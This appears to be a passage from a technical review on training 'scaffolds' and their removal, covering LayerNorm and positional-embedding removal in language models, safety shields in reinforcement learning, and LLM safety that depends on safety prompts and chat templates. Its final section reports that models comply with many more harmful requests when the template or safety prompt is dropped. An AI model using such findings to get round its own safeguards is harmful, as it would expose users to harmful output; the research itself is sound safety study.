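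The tiny networks, synthetic tasks and fixed retraining budget limit what these results can establish. The budget matters because the finished networks might have recovered later. Aquino-Michaels studied another recall task, on which networks typically stay near chance for hundreds or thousands of steps and then improve suddenly. Under the original schedule of 2,000 steps, only 3 of 16 ordinary networks solved it. With 12,000 steps and a constant learning rate, 14 of 16 did. A score of 17.8% may therefore describe a network that had not yet reached its sudden improvement. Yang and colleagues also do not report fading the gate of a finished network, which a developer who discovered the dependency late would most want to try.

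### Removing normalisation from GPT-2

Almost all large language models contain layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which keeps the numbers inside the network from growing or shrinking out of control during training. For each token, it takes the list of numbers x that represents the token, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

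LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Interpretability researchers would like to remove layer normalization because it divides activations by their standard deviation, which makes the effect of each part of the network depend on all the others.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, showed that LayerNorm can be removed from GPT-2 Small. He replaced σ, the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, with its average over a few texts, which amounts to mean ablation. When he did this in every normalisation layer at once, the model never recovered, and its loss either stayed far above 20 or stopped being a valid number. When he froze the layers one after another, with a little fine-tuning in between, the loss sometimes jumped to about 20 but came back down.

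Heimersheim tried five schedules for removing normalisation. The slowest, which spread the removals most widely, avoided large jumps in loss but finished at 3.006, slightly behind the best schedule at 3.000. A schedule that froze most of the layers together at step 50 finished at 3.130. A model that kept its normalisation and had the same fine-tuning as the best one reached 2.966.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. They treated the normalisation in each layer as three separate parts, because the part that feeds the attention values is especially sensitive. With the final normalisation before the output, this made 145 removals:

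| Normalisation removed, from first layer to last | Fine-tuning steps | Gap between removals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the feed-forward part of each layer | 50 to 238 | 4 steps |
| Before the attention queries and keys | 242 to 430 | 4 steps |
| Before the attention values | 434 to 716 | 6 steps |
| Before the output | 722 | |

Fine-tuning the released model took 800 steps, or about 413 million tokens. It used 26 hours of GPU time, compared with 14 hours for the same number of steps without removing anything.

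Baroni and colleagues also prepared the model for the change. They added a penalty to the loss whenever σ differed between positions in a text, so that a constant became a better substitute. An earlier version of the method without this penalty worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models. The table gives the loss on text of the same kind as the fine-tuning data:

| Model | Fine-tuned with normalisation | Fine-tuned while removing it | Difference |
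|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The gap is small, since a difference of 0.025 raises perplexity by about 2.6%. The researchers expected longer fine-tuning to close it, but it stayed roughly constant, so it seems to be real.

Average loss on familiar text makes removing normalisation look safer than it is. On a broader collection called The Pile, the altered GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three of the 10,000 passages accounted for the high mean. They contained characters or character combinations missing from the fine-tuning data, such as a tab straight after a line break, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. The median loss was almost normal, at 1.09 against 1.01. Normalisation presumably limits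 how extreme the model's output can become on unfamiliar input.

The altered models were also too confident. In GPT-2 Medium, three neurons that help regulate confidence stopped having any effect, because they work through the final normalisation.

Gradual removal was not always necessary or sufficient. In some runs, Baroni and colleagues could remove the normalisation for the feed-forward parts, or for the queries and keys, in all layers at once, but they always needed gaps between removals for the values. Other runs failed completely even with one removal at a time, most often while they were removing the normalisation for the values.

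### Dropping positional embeddings

Gelberg and colleagues deleted positional embeddings, a much larger part of how a language model works, from every layer at once. Their method, DroPE, targets the most common kind, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. A model trained on short texts performs badly on longer ones because they produce angles that did not occur in training. Existing remedies rescale the angles, but this also distorts the attention that finds distant information by its content.

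After the deletion, the model needs a period of ordinary training at its original text length, which the researchers call recalibration. In the experiment described earlier, it took the place of the last 2,000 of 16,000 training steps, so the procedure added no training cost. They also applied it to three models that other developers had already trained:

| Model | Recalibration | Average on standard short-text tests, before → after | Average on long-text tests, best rescaling method → DroPE |
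|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 30 to 120 billion tokens | 53.1 → 53.4 | 19.9 → 30.5 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 20 billion tokens | 60.3 → 60.6 | 18.5 → 21.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 20 billion tokens | Not reported | 21.9 → 26.1 |

The smallest model regained more than 95% of its original performance within 5 billion tokens, 0.8% as many as it had trained on before. Gelberg and colleagues report that recalibrating the two larger models took 2% and 0.5% as much training as pretraining. The long-text averages cover different tests for different models, so they can only be compared within a row.

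When the researchers hid a fact in a text eight times as long as those SmolLM-360M had trained on, the recalibrated model retrieved it 52.2% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the best alternative. The method still needs a small adjustment for long texts, because the researchers also tuned one number that controls how sharply the model focuses its attention.

Recalibrating SmolLM-360M quickly without positional embeddings required adding normalisation to the queries and keys. At a high learning rate, training without this normalisation became unstable and ended at a loss of 6.33, compared with 2.50 when it was added. At a lower learning rate, the model reached 2.53 without it. A developer who wants a simpler model could accept the slightly higher loss and leave the normalisation out.

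### Whether to drop them early or late

Gelberg and colleagues also tested the timing. They trained a model with half a billion weights for 16,000 steps in total and deleted its positional embeddings at different points:

| Embeddings deleted at | Steps without them | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 16,000 | 23.77 |
| Step 8,000 | 8,000 | 22.42 |
| Step 14,000 | 2,000 | 21.73 |
| Never | 0 | 21.72 |

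Deleting the scaffold later gave a better model, even though it left less time to adapt. In the experiments with blurred photographs, by contrast, waiting too long did lasting harm.

The researchers label the last model "DroPE @ 16K" and cite it as the best result, but that model never had to work without its embeddings. The finding therefore rests on three deletion times. It doesn't show that developers should delete the embeddings as late as possible, because at some point after step 14,000 too few steps would remain for the model to recover.

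This experiment also doesn't test entrenchment, because the researchers fixed the total number of steps instead of the number after the deletion. The result combines the benefit of training longer with embeddings and any extra difficulty in removing them. However, any such difficulty was small enough to overcome in 2,000 steps.

Gelberg and colleagues' analysis of early training suggests why positional embeddings are most useful at the start. A new model represents all tokens almost identically, so without positional embeddings it spreads its attention almost evenly over the preceding tokens. The gradient towards a pattern such as "attend to the previous token" is then very small, and they prove an upper limit on it. Positional embeddings provide a stronger gradient from the first step. Once the patterns exist, the model has another source of positional information, because each token can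 draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Earlier work that they cite proves that a single attention layer can recover exact positions from this restriction.

### Two scaffolds from other kinds of network

The memory networks of Aquino-Michaels fall between the recall networks and the language models. Their scaffold evens out the strong and weak directions in the network's memory, which makes it easier to learn which stored item to retrieve. Removing it abruptly, without retraining, reduced mean accuracy from 97% to 88%.

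Fading the scaffold avoided this loss. Aquino-Michaels blended the altered memory with the plain one and shifted the balance to the plain one over the last 30% of training. Twelve of 16 networks then solved the task without the scaffold, one fewer than when it stayed in place, at a mean accuracy of 98.4%. The additional failure apparently occurred because that network began to solve the task only after the fade had started. He then started the fade 200 steps after a network reached 80% accuracy and ran it over 500 steps. Thirteen of 16 succeeded, as many as with the scaffold left in place, and their mean accuracy was 99.6%.

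This doesn't prove that the gradual fade was necessary, because the abruptly altered networks had no chance to retrain. The scaffold itself may also have been unnecessary. Of 16 ordinary networks, 14 succeeded with 12,000 steps, which took about as much computing time as 2,000 steps with the scaffold because each step with it took about six times as long.

One image generator kept a large benefit after its scaffold was abruptly removed. In *Scaffold Then Internalize*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion transformers, which produce images by gradually removing noise. Early in training, they replaced the keys and values in one attention layer with ones derived from a separate, already trained image model that was given the clean picture. The generator can't use this scaffold after training, because no clean picture exists when it creates a new image.

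They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. After 100,000 steps, an ordinary model scored 39.4, while a model that had used the scaffold early on and then lost it abruptly scored 22.45. The scaffold's benefit still showed at 400,000 steps, long after the removal, when the ordinary model scored 17.2 and the other scored 9.49.

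Fu and colleagues improved the results further by training the network to reproduce what the scaffold had supplied, a direct form of internalisation. If K and V are the network's own keys and values and K̄ and V̄ are the scaffold's, the extra loss is

L = (1/|K|) ‖K − K̄‖² + (1/|V|) ‖V − V̄‖²

where |K| and |V| are the numbers of items in each. The training program treats K̄ and V̄ as fixed targets, so the network has to move towards them. With this loss, FID fell to 14.51 at 100,000 steps and 7.21 at 400,000. Adding a gradual fade gave no further improvement. They tested the fade only together with the internalisation loss, so it might still have helped without it.

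### Why some networks recover and others don't

No experiment has varied one factor at a time across these cases, so any explanation of the differences is an inference. The most plausible one is that abrupt removal is safe when the network could have learned the task reasonably well without the scaffold:

| Scaffold | Network that never had it | Network that lost it abruptly, after further training |
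|---|---|---|
| Positional bias in recall networks | 9.1% accuracy | 17.8% to 29.3%, against 73.4% with fading |
| Positional embeddings in a language model | Perplexity 23.77 | 21.73, against 21.72 if it kept them |
| Image features in a diffusion transformer | FID 39.4 | FID 22.45 |

(The recall figures leave out the switch at step 600, and the FID figures are for 100,000 steps.) The language model and the image generator can both make progress without their scaffolds, so the gradient can still improve them after removal. But the recall networks hardly learn without the bias. The linear-function task fits the same pattern, because networks learned it without the bias and gained little from fading.

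The amount of retraining is a less convincing explanation. The finished recall networks were trained for an extra 71% of their original run, whereas the language model recovered in 2,000 steps after an original run of 14,000. Model size could matter, since a large network may already contain other mechanisms that can take over, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to test this.

LayerNorm doesn't fit the pattern as well. Baroni and colleagues suggest that removing it disrupts training because later parts of the network depend on inputs of a steady size. If every layer's scale is slightly wrong, the errors can build up across layers until the gradients are useless. Removing one LayerNorm at a time lets the remaining ones limit these errors. The problem is instability rather than a missing skill, which may be why penalizing variation in σ helped so much.

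### A procedure for withdrawing a scaffold

The following procedure combines the parts that worked. It has not been tested as a whole, and the advice about when to pause or go back is a practical suggestion.

1. **Check whether the model needs the scaffold.** Train a control without it, and give the control enough time and a suitable learning rate. If the control does nearly as well, leave the scaffold out. If it learns the task but more slowly, delete the scaffold from a copy of the main model and retrain briefly. This is cheaper than designing a fade, and it may be all that is necessary.

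2. **Hold the scaffold until the model has learned the task.** Start the fade when performance reaches a set level instead of at a fixed step, because some runs learn much later than others. Save a copy at this point.

3. **Fade it while training continues.** Lower the gate in many small steps and slow down near zero. If the scaffold is a repeated part with no gate, such as LayerNorm, remove one instance at a time. Measure performance at the current setting throughout. If it drops sharply and doesn't recover, return to the saved copy and use smaller steps. A loss that trains the model to reproduce the scaffold's output can make the change easier.

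4. **Train without it.** Keep the gate at exactly zero and leave a substantial part of the budget for this stage. The learning rate must still be high enough for the model to change. In the main recall experiment, this stage took up 71% of all training steps.

5. **Test at zero.** Remove the component from the code or force its gate to zero before measuring anything. An ordinary evaluation can silently turn it back on. In the larger faded network of Yang and colleagues, the stored gate value had never been trained, and using it reduced accuracy from 73.1% to 43.2%. Include unusual inputs and check the model's confidence as well as its average score, since a few passages in 10,000 were enough to expose the worst failure of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm.

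If a developer discovers the dependency only after training, brief retraining with the component deleted is still the first thing to try. If that fails, the developer can either fade out the scaffold in the finished model, which the recall experiments didn't test, or go back to an earlier copy. For a safety scaffold, both the fading and the test with the scaffold at zero should begin in simulation.

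## When a reinforcement learning agent leans on its safety filter

A safety filter checks every action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. It prevents accidents during training but hides the agent's mistakes, so an agent that loses its filter after training can do worse than one that never had a filter.

### How a filter decides

When an agent chooses from a list of separate actions, researchers usually call the filter a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two types. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose first, then replaces an unsafe choice with a safe action such as braking.

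Both types need a model of the environment that includes everything relevant to safety. From this model, a program calculates the risk of taking action a in state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of an accident that the agent can achieve from s′. The shield allows the action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where turning left has a risk of 1%, going straight 4% and turning right 30%. With a threshold of 5%, the shield blocks the right turn. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky one.

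The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, so the figures can be far too low for an agent that has lost its shield.

### Why the agent may not learn what is unsafe

A pre-shield stops the agent from taking unsafe actions, so the agent never receives a low reward for them. The speed filter described earlier withholds the same training signal. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) points out that, without this signal, an unsafe action may look like a safe alternative to the agent and become part of its final policy.

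Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example that shows the effect on the network. Game-playing agents often train with a mask that hides moves the rules forbid, which works just like a pre-shield. In the example, the network gives each of four actions a score of 1, so each has a probability of 25%. The mask then replaces the third score with a huge negative number, which leaves the other three actions with 33% each. The agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. Training changes the scores in proportion to these gradients:

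| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (forbidden) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With the mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

After one masked update with a learning rate of 1, the scores are 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. The update lowered the scores of the unused valid actions and left the forbidden action's score at 1. If the developer then removed the mask, the agent would choose the forbidden action 23% of the time and each unused valid action only 16% of the time. In a real network the actions share weights, so the forbidden action's score can still change, but training never penalizes the action for being forbidden.

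### An early test with action masks

Huang and Ontañón also measured what happens when the mask disappears after training. Their agent played a small strategy game in which a worker collects resources for up to 200 steps. At each step the agent first picks a square on the map, and usually only two squares hold a unit it can use. A random pick is therefore right 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% of the time on the largest. The scores are averages over four training runs:

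| Map | Score with the mask | Score without the mask | Invalid unit choices per game without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

The agents came to depend on the mask, especially on the larger maps, but they kept a good deal of skill. Agents trained without a mask and penalized for each invalid action never scored above 1 on the three larger maps. They took few invalid actions but hardly ever found the resources.

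An invalid action in this game only wastes a turn, so the agent can make 150 of them and still score 17. An agent that loses a safety filter may be unable to recover from even one unsafe action.

### The Snake experiments

Könighofer and colleagues tested shields on a two-player version of Snake. A player wins by eating all its own apples first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield works out how likely each corridor is to lead to a collision within a set number of moves and blocks those that are too risky.

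The researchers trained agents whose rewards encouraged them to take risks. One agent had no shield and another had an ordinary shield that blocked any choice with a risk above 1%. Two more had "informed" shields, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every action they blocked. One informed shield blocked risks above 1% and the other only risks above 50%. Each finished agent then played 1,000 games with no shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield:

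| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary, 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Informed, 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Informed, 50% | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents won about equally often, so a developer who tested only the protected system would have missed the dependency. With the shield off, the agent that had trained behind the ordinary shield had a win rate 17 percentage points lower than the agent that had trained unprotected. Removing the shield immediately lowered the shield-trained agent's win rate by 20.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the unprotected agent.

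The penalties closed less than half of the gap between the shielded and unprotected agents. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were hard to learn from because they applied to actions that might lead to a collision several moves later. An unprotected agent receives its penalty when it crashes. The paper reports one agent for each type of training, and the difference between 776 and 741 wins is small enough to be chance, so these results are poor evidence about which threshold is better.

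The researchers conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one in deployment. But they didn't retrain any of these agents without the shield, so the experiment measures only the gap immediately after the shield is removed.

### Penalising the agent for each correction

*CBF-RL* got much better results from a penalty that depends on how unsafe the proposal was. Its filter uses a control barrier function h(q), which is positive when the robot's position q is safe and negative when it is not. In the main navigation task, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter requires the robot's velocity v to satisfy

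∇h · v ≥ −αh

The gradient ∇h points directly away from the nearest obstacle, so ∇h · v is the speed at which the robot moves away from it, and is negative if the robot is approaching. The rule therefore limits the approach speed to α times the remaining distance. If the proposed velocity breaks the rule, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies it:

v_safe = v + (−αh − ∇h · v) ∇h / ‖∇h‖²

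Suppose a robot is half a metre from a pillar and α is 2, so it may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. Its policy outputs a velocity of 3 metres per second towards the pillar and 1 metre per second sideways. The filter cuts the approach speed to 1 metre per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The formula gives the safe velocity directly, so the training program doesn't have to search for one at every step, which saves a lot of computation when it simulates 4,096 robots at once.

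The rule guarantees safety only for a robot that can adjust its velocity continuously, but a simulator moves the robot in short steps. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting error shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

The filter alone would still hide the mistake, so the researchers add this term to the reward:

r = min(∇h · v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

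The first part is the amount by which the proposal exceeds the speed limit. The rest falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction gets larger, at a rate that σ controls. In the example, with σ at the researchers' setting of 0.5, the term is about −3. If the robot had proposed an approach speed of 1.1 metres per second, the filter would have produced the same movement, but the term would be only −0.14. The agent can now learn that one proposal was much worse than the other. The navigation task multiplies these values by 100.

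The researchers trained agents with the filter, the penalty, both or neither, and tested them in 1,000 random environments. An agent succeeded if it reached the goal without hitting anything:

| Training | Success with the filter (%) | Success without the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Not tested | 51.4 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9 |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |

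Training with the filter alone immediately produced a 60-point gap between the agent's failure rates with and without the filter. When the filter was removed, this agent did worse than one trained without it. Adding the penalty reduced the gap to about 6 points. The agent had learned to do most of what the filter did, although it still failed in 7.3% of environments without the filter, compared with 1.0% with it.

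This was mostly due to the penalty. Agents trained with the penalty alone succeeded 91.9% of the time, and a difference of 0.8 points across 1,000 environments could easily be due to chance. The filter's clearest benefits were fewer accidents and faster learning during training. It may also have made the agent more robust. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, agents trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the time without the filter, compared with 87.6% for those trained with the penalty alone.

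The unprotected agent is a weak baseline because it lost only 1 point for a collision, while it could earn up to 20 points per step by moving towards the goal. A developer could probably have improved on 51.4% just by increasing the collision penalty.

The researchers also trained a humanoid robot with the filter and the penalty in simulation, then ran it without the filter in the real world. It steered around obstacles even when the researchers commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, while a policy trained without the filter or the penalty stumbled on them. These demonstrations are encouraging, but the researchers report no success rates and did not include a robot trained with the filter alone.

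It is unclear why penalties worked so much better here than in Snake. The informed shields gave the same −100 penalty for every blocked action, however dangerous. In *CBF-RL*, a slightly safer proposal always receives a slightly smaller penalty, so the agent can improve gradually. Avoiding stationary obstacles is also easier than predicting another snake's movements.

### Switching the shield off during training

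A developer can also remove the shield partway through training and let the agent learn from the consequences. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using six grid-based tasks in which the agent can't see everything around it, such as crossing a maze of traps or escaping from a faster robot. The shield was fully on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes.

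In one version, the researchers then switched the shield off abruptly. In the other, they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. This is a form of fading, but the shield is either fully on or fully off at any given moment, and it is off more and more often. When it is off, an unsafe action goes ahead and the agent learns from the result. The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks:

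| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Even with the abrupt switch, the agents committed about half as many violations after learning as agents that had never had a shield. With the gradual switch, they committed almost none and earned about as much reward as agents that kept the shield. The 27 violations during learning partly reflect the protection that remained while the shield was fading, so the figures after learning are a fairer comparison.

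The shield probably helped so much because these tasks are hard to learn without it. In the trap maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one kept going for about 47 steps and reached the exit. The shielded agent therefore learned early that reaching the exit brings a reward, which still helped after the shield was removed.

These agents also had a program that used past observations to list the states they could be in. They became largely independent of the shield but not of this program. The researchers left it on when they removed the shield, and they note that an agent trained with it can't run without it.

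Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield mainly when it is overly cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. Even five violations would be too many for a surgical robot. A fading shield lets some unsafe actions through by design, so developers of physical systems should fade it only in simulation.

### The case for leaving the filter on

A dependency does no harm if the component it relies on is always there. Nobody trains a car's driver-assistance system to work without brakes, for example. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes a formal version of this argument against the common belief that a filter limits how well an agent can eventually perform.

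The definition of a perfect safety filter starts from the largest set of states in which an agent can stay safe forever. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside that set. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe.

The main result follows from these two properties. Let J be the highest long-run reward that any completely safe policy can earn. The safe policy that earns J proposes only safe actions, so a perfect filter leaves it unchanged and it still earns J. Whatever else an agent proposes, the filter makes the resulting behaviour safe, so it can't earn more than J. The best result with the filter is therefore exactly J. If training in the filtered environment gets within ε of the best result there, the policy and filter together earn within ε of what the best safe policy earns.

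The proof makes several assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time.
- Every training episode starts in a safe state.
- The environment's behaviour and the reward function stay the same, and rewards can't grow without limit.
- The developer runs the policy with the same filter after training.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem guarantees nothing about how the policy performs without the filter. A policy that always proposes full speed could be optimal with the filter and crash immediately without it. The filter-only agent in *CBF-RL* is therefore not a counterexample, even though it succeeded 98.8% of the time with its filter and 38.7% without. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly training reaches the optimum.

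Perfect filters are hard to build. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method can't handle more than about six continuous dimensions, while their test environments, from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, have more than 40. They used two approximate filters on a simulated car. One was a neural network that estimated whether an action was safe. The other simulated the car taking the action and then trying to stop, and allowed the action only if the car stopped safely.

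The filter that simulated stopping allowed no violations in any of five training runs on either of two tasks. The neural network filter allowed some, but fewer than ordinary training or a standard method that limits expected violations. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the alternatives. But the stopping filter works because a stationary car is known to be safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, so its developers would need another fallback they could prove safe.

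### Policies that cooperate with their filter

If the filter will stay on during deployment, training with it can produce a better policy than adding it after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with the filter on and kept it on for the matches, a method they call S2C.

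They also extended the optimality proof to two-player games. With perfect filters, if neither player can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The proof doesn't cover imperfect filters or opponents that may act unsafely, although some opponents in the experiments had no filter.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained policies with four other safety methods and no filter, then tested each one with and without the S2C filter. They played a symmetric game, in which both robots had the same task, and an asymmetric one, in which one robot attacked and the other defended. These are the win rates in simulation, in per cent:

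| Training method | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, filter added | Asymmetric, no filter | Asymmetric, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode at a violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Adjustable penalty for violations | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| S2C, trained with the filter | Not tested | 76.5 | Not tested | 77.5 |

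Adding the filter after training made every method safer in the symmetric game, by up to 22 percentage points, but it hardly helped them win. In the asymmetric game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four methods, in one case by 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves and the filter kept interrupting them. S2C policies had learned to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics it rarely needed to correct.

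This reverses the usual dependency, since the policy does badly when a component that was absent in training is added. It doesn't always happen. The Snake agent trained without a shield won 913 games when first given one, about as many as the agents that had trained with one. Snake's shield acts only at crossings, and choosing a different corridor may disrupt an agent's plan less than changing a running robot's leg movements.

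Wu and colleagues never tested S2C's policies without the filter, so they did not show whether cooperating with a filter also reduces dependence on it. It might, since a policy that rarely triggers corrections should rarely need them, but S2C rewards only winning, not avoiding corrections as such. Even with the filter on, S2C robots committed a violation in 10% of symmetric matches.

### Keeping the filter or preparing for its absence

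The choice depends on how often the filter will be missing or wrong. If it is unavailable in a share u of trials, the overall failure rate is

F = (1 − u) · F_with + u · F_without

With the results from *CBF-RL*, this gives the following failure rates, in per cent:

| Training | Filter always on | Missing in 1% of trials | Missing in 10% of trials | Never on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 1.2 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 61.3 |
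| Filter and penalty | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 7.3 |

A filter-dependent agent whose filter is missing 10% of the time fails about as often as the other agent does with no filter. The formula assumes outages happen at random. But a filter may be most likely to fail when the agent most needs it, for example when fog blinds the sensors that measure the distance to an obstacle. The failure rate would then be higher than the rate in the table.

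If the filter is reliable and will always be present, developers should train with it and keep the same filter on after training. They should treat any later change to the filter as a partial removal that needs its own tests. Training the policy to be safe without the filter is still useful as a second layer of protection. In the navigation task, adding the penalty did not reduce success with the filter on, but developers should check this for their own task, since a strong penalty could make an agent too cautious to do its job.

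Some systems can't run a filter after training, because the robot's onboard computer may be too slow or its sensors too noisy for the filter to judge distances correctly. *CBF-RL* aims for a humanoid that works without a filter for these reasons. For such systems, the penalty should be part of training from the start. Developers can then gradually remove the filter in simulation and continue training without it, so that the policy encounters the situations the filter had prevented. If the policy still fails too often, the system isn't ready to operate without a filter.

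Developers can learn much about the dependency before they switch off the filter by recording every correction it makes. If the filter changed nothing during a successful trial, the agent would have succeeded in that trial without it. The share of such trials is a lower limit on the success rate without the filter, provided the test conditions are the same. For a pre-shield, developers also have to record what the agent would have chosen from the full list of actions. Trials with corrections are less informative because, without the filter, the agent might have recovered from the unsafe action or might have crashed, and developers need a simulator to find out which.

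## When a language model's good behaviour depends on its prompt

A language model can depend on text in its input, much as a robot can depend on a safety filter. Developers surround each user's message with text that the user normally doesn't see, and the model may behave well only when that text is there.

Part of this text is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. If it includes instructions to avoid harm, researchers call it a safety prompt. The rest comes from the chat template, the format that turns a conversation into a single sequence of text, with special markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends.

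Training with a fixed prompt or template c adjusts the weights to lower the average of

−log p(y | c, x)

where x is the user's message and y is the desired answer. This loss measures the model's behaviour only when c is present. Some of what the model learns usually carries over to inputs without c. But if c appears in every example, no example penalises the model for making the new behaviour conditional on it.

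### Fine-tuning with and without a safety prompt

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, showed how much the prompt can matter for safety. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 2-Chat with 7 billion weights, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, on school maths problems. The last column gives the share of 400 harmful requests for which GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave the model's answer the highest possible score for harmfulness:

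| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in testing | Maths score (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| No | No | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| No | Yes | 30.0 | 1.1 |
| Yes | No | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5 | 18.1 |

The maths problems contained nothing harmful, but fine-tuning on them still made the model less safe. The model became least safe when the safety prompt was present during both fine-tuning and testing. In that version of the training data, a helpful answer always followed the safety prompt, so the prompt may have become a cue to answer rather than to be careful. The model fine-tuned without the prompt never learned this association. Adding the prompt only for testing reduced its harmful answers to 1.1%, but also lowered its maths score by about 3 points.

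Lyu and colleagues call this strategy "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", and it also helped with Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data worked well against harmful requests that resembled the examples, but much less well against requests in an unfamiliar form. Pure Tuning, Safe Testing reduced harmful answers to the unfamiliar requests too.

But this strategy doesn't make the model safe without its safety prompt. Before fine-tuning, removing the prompt raised harmful answers by 2.8 points. After fine-tuning without the prompt, removing it at test time raised them by 9.9 points. A developer who uses this strategy therefore has to make sure the safety prompt is always there.

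### Safety tied to the chat template

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025, cited in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, 2026) argue that the safety mechanisms of aligned models tend to be anchored in the template region, the part of the input that the chat template supplies. If so, we would expect a model to refuse less reliably without the template.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that fit this prediction. A Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 12.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench with its chat template in place and 35.4% without it. Removing the template also raised the rate from 11.6% to 17.8% for a Gemma model and from 17.7% to 33.9% for a Qwen model.

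The study's main subject is knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each next word. Budathoki and colleagues trained the three models as students on harmless instructions, either with the chat template or as plain text. The table shows how often each one complied with harmful requests from another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, in per cent:

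| Student | Test format | Before distillation | Distilled with the template | Distilled without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Template | 26.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3B | Plain text | 35.2 | 54.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2B | Template | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2B | Plain text | 19.9 | 71.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 3B | Template | 36.3 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen 3B | Plain text | 44.9 | 54.1 | 57.7 |

When students are tested with the template, distilling without it seems to preserve safety almost completely. On plain text, however, all six distilled students were much less safe than the original models, and the Qwen student distilled without the template was the least safe of its family. A developer who tested only with the standard template would therefore have missed most of the loss of safety. Results on HarmBench were less consistent. On plain text, the Llama student distilled without the template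 complied slightly less often than the original, at 33.3% against 35.4%.

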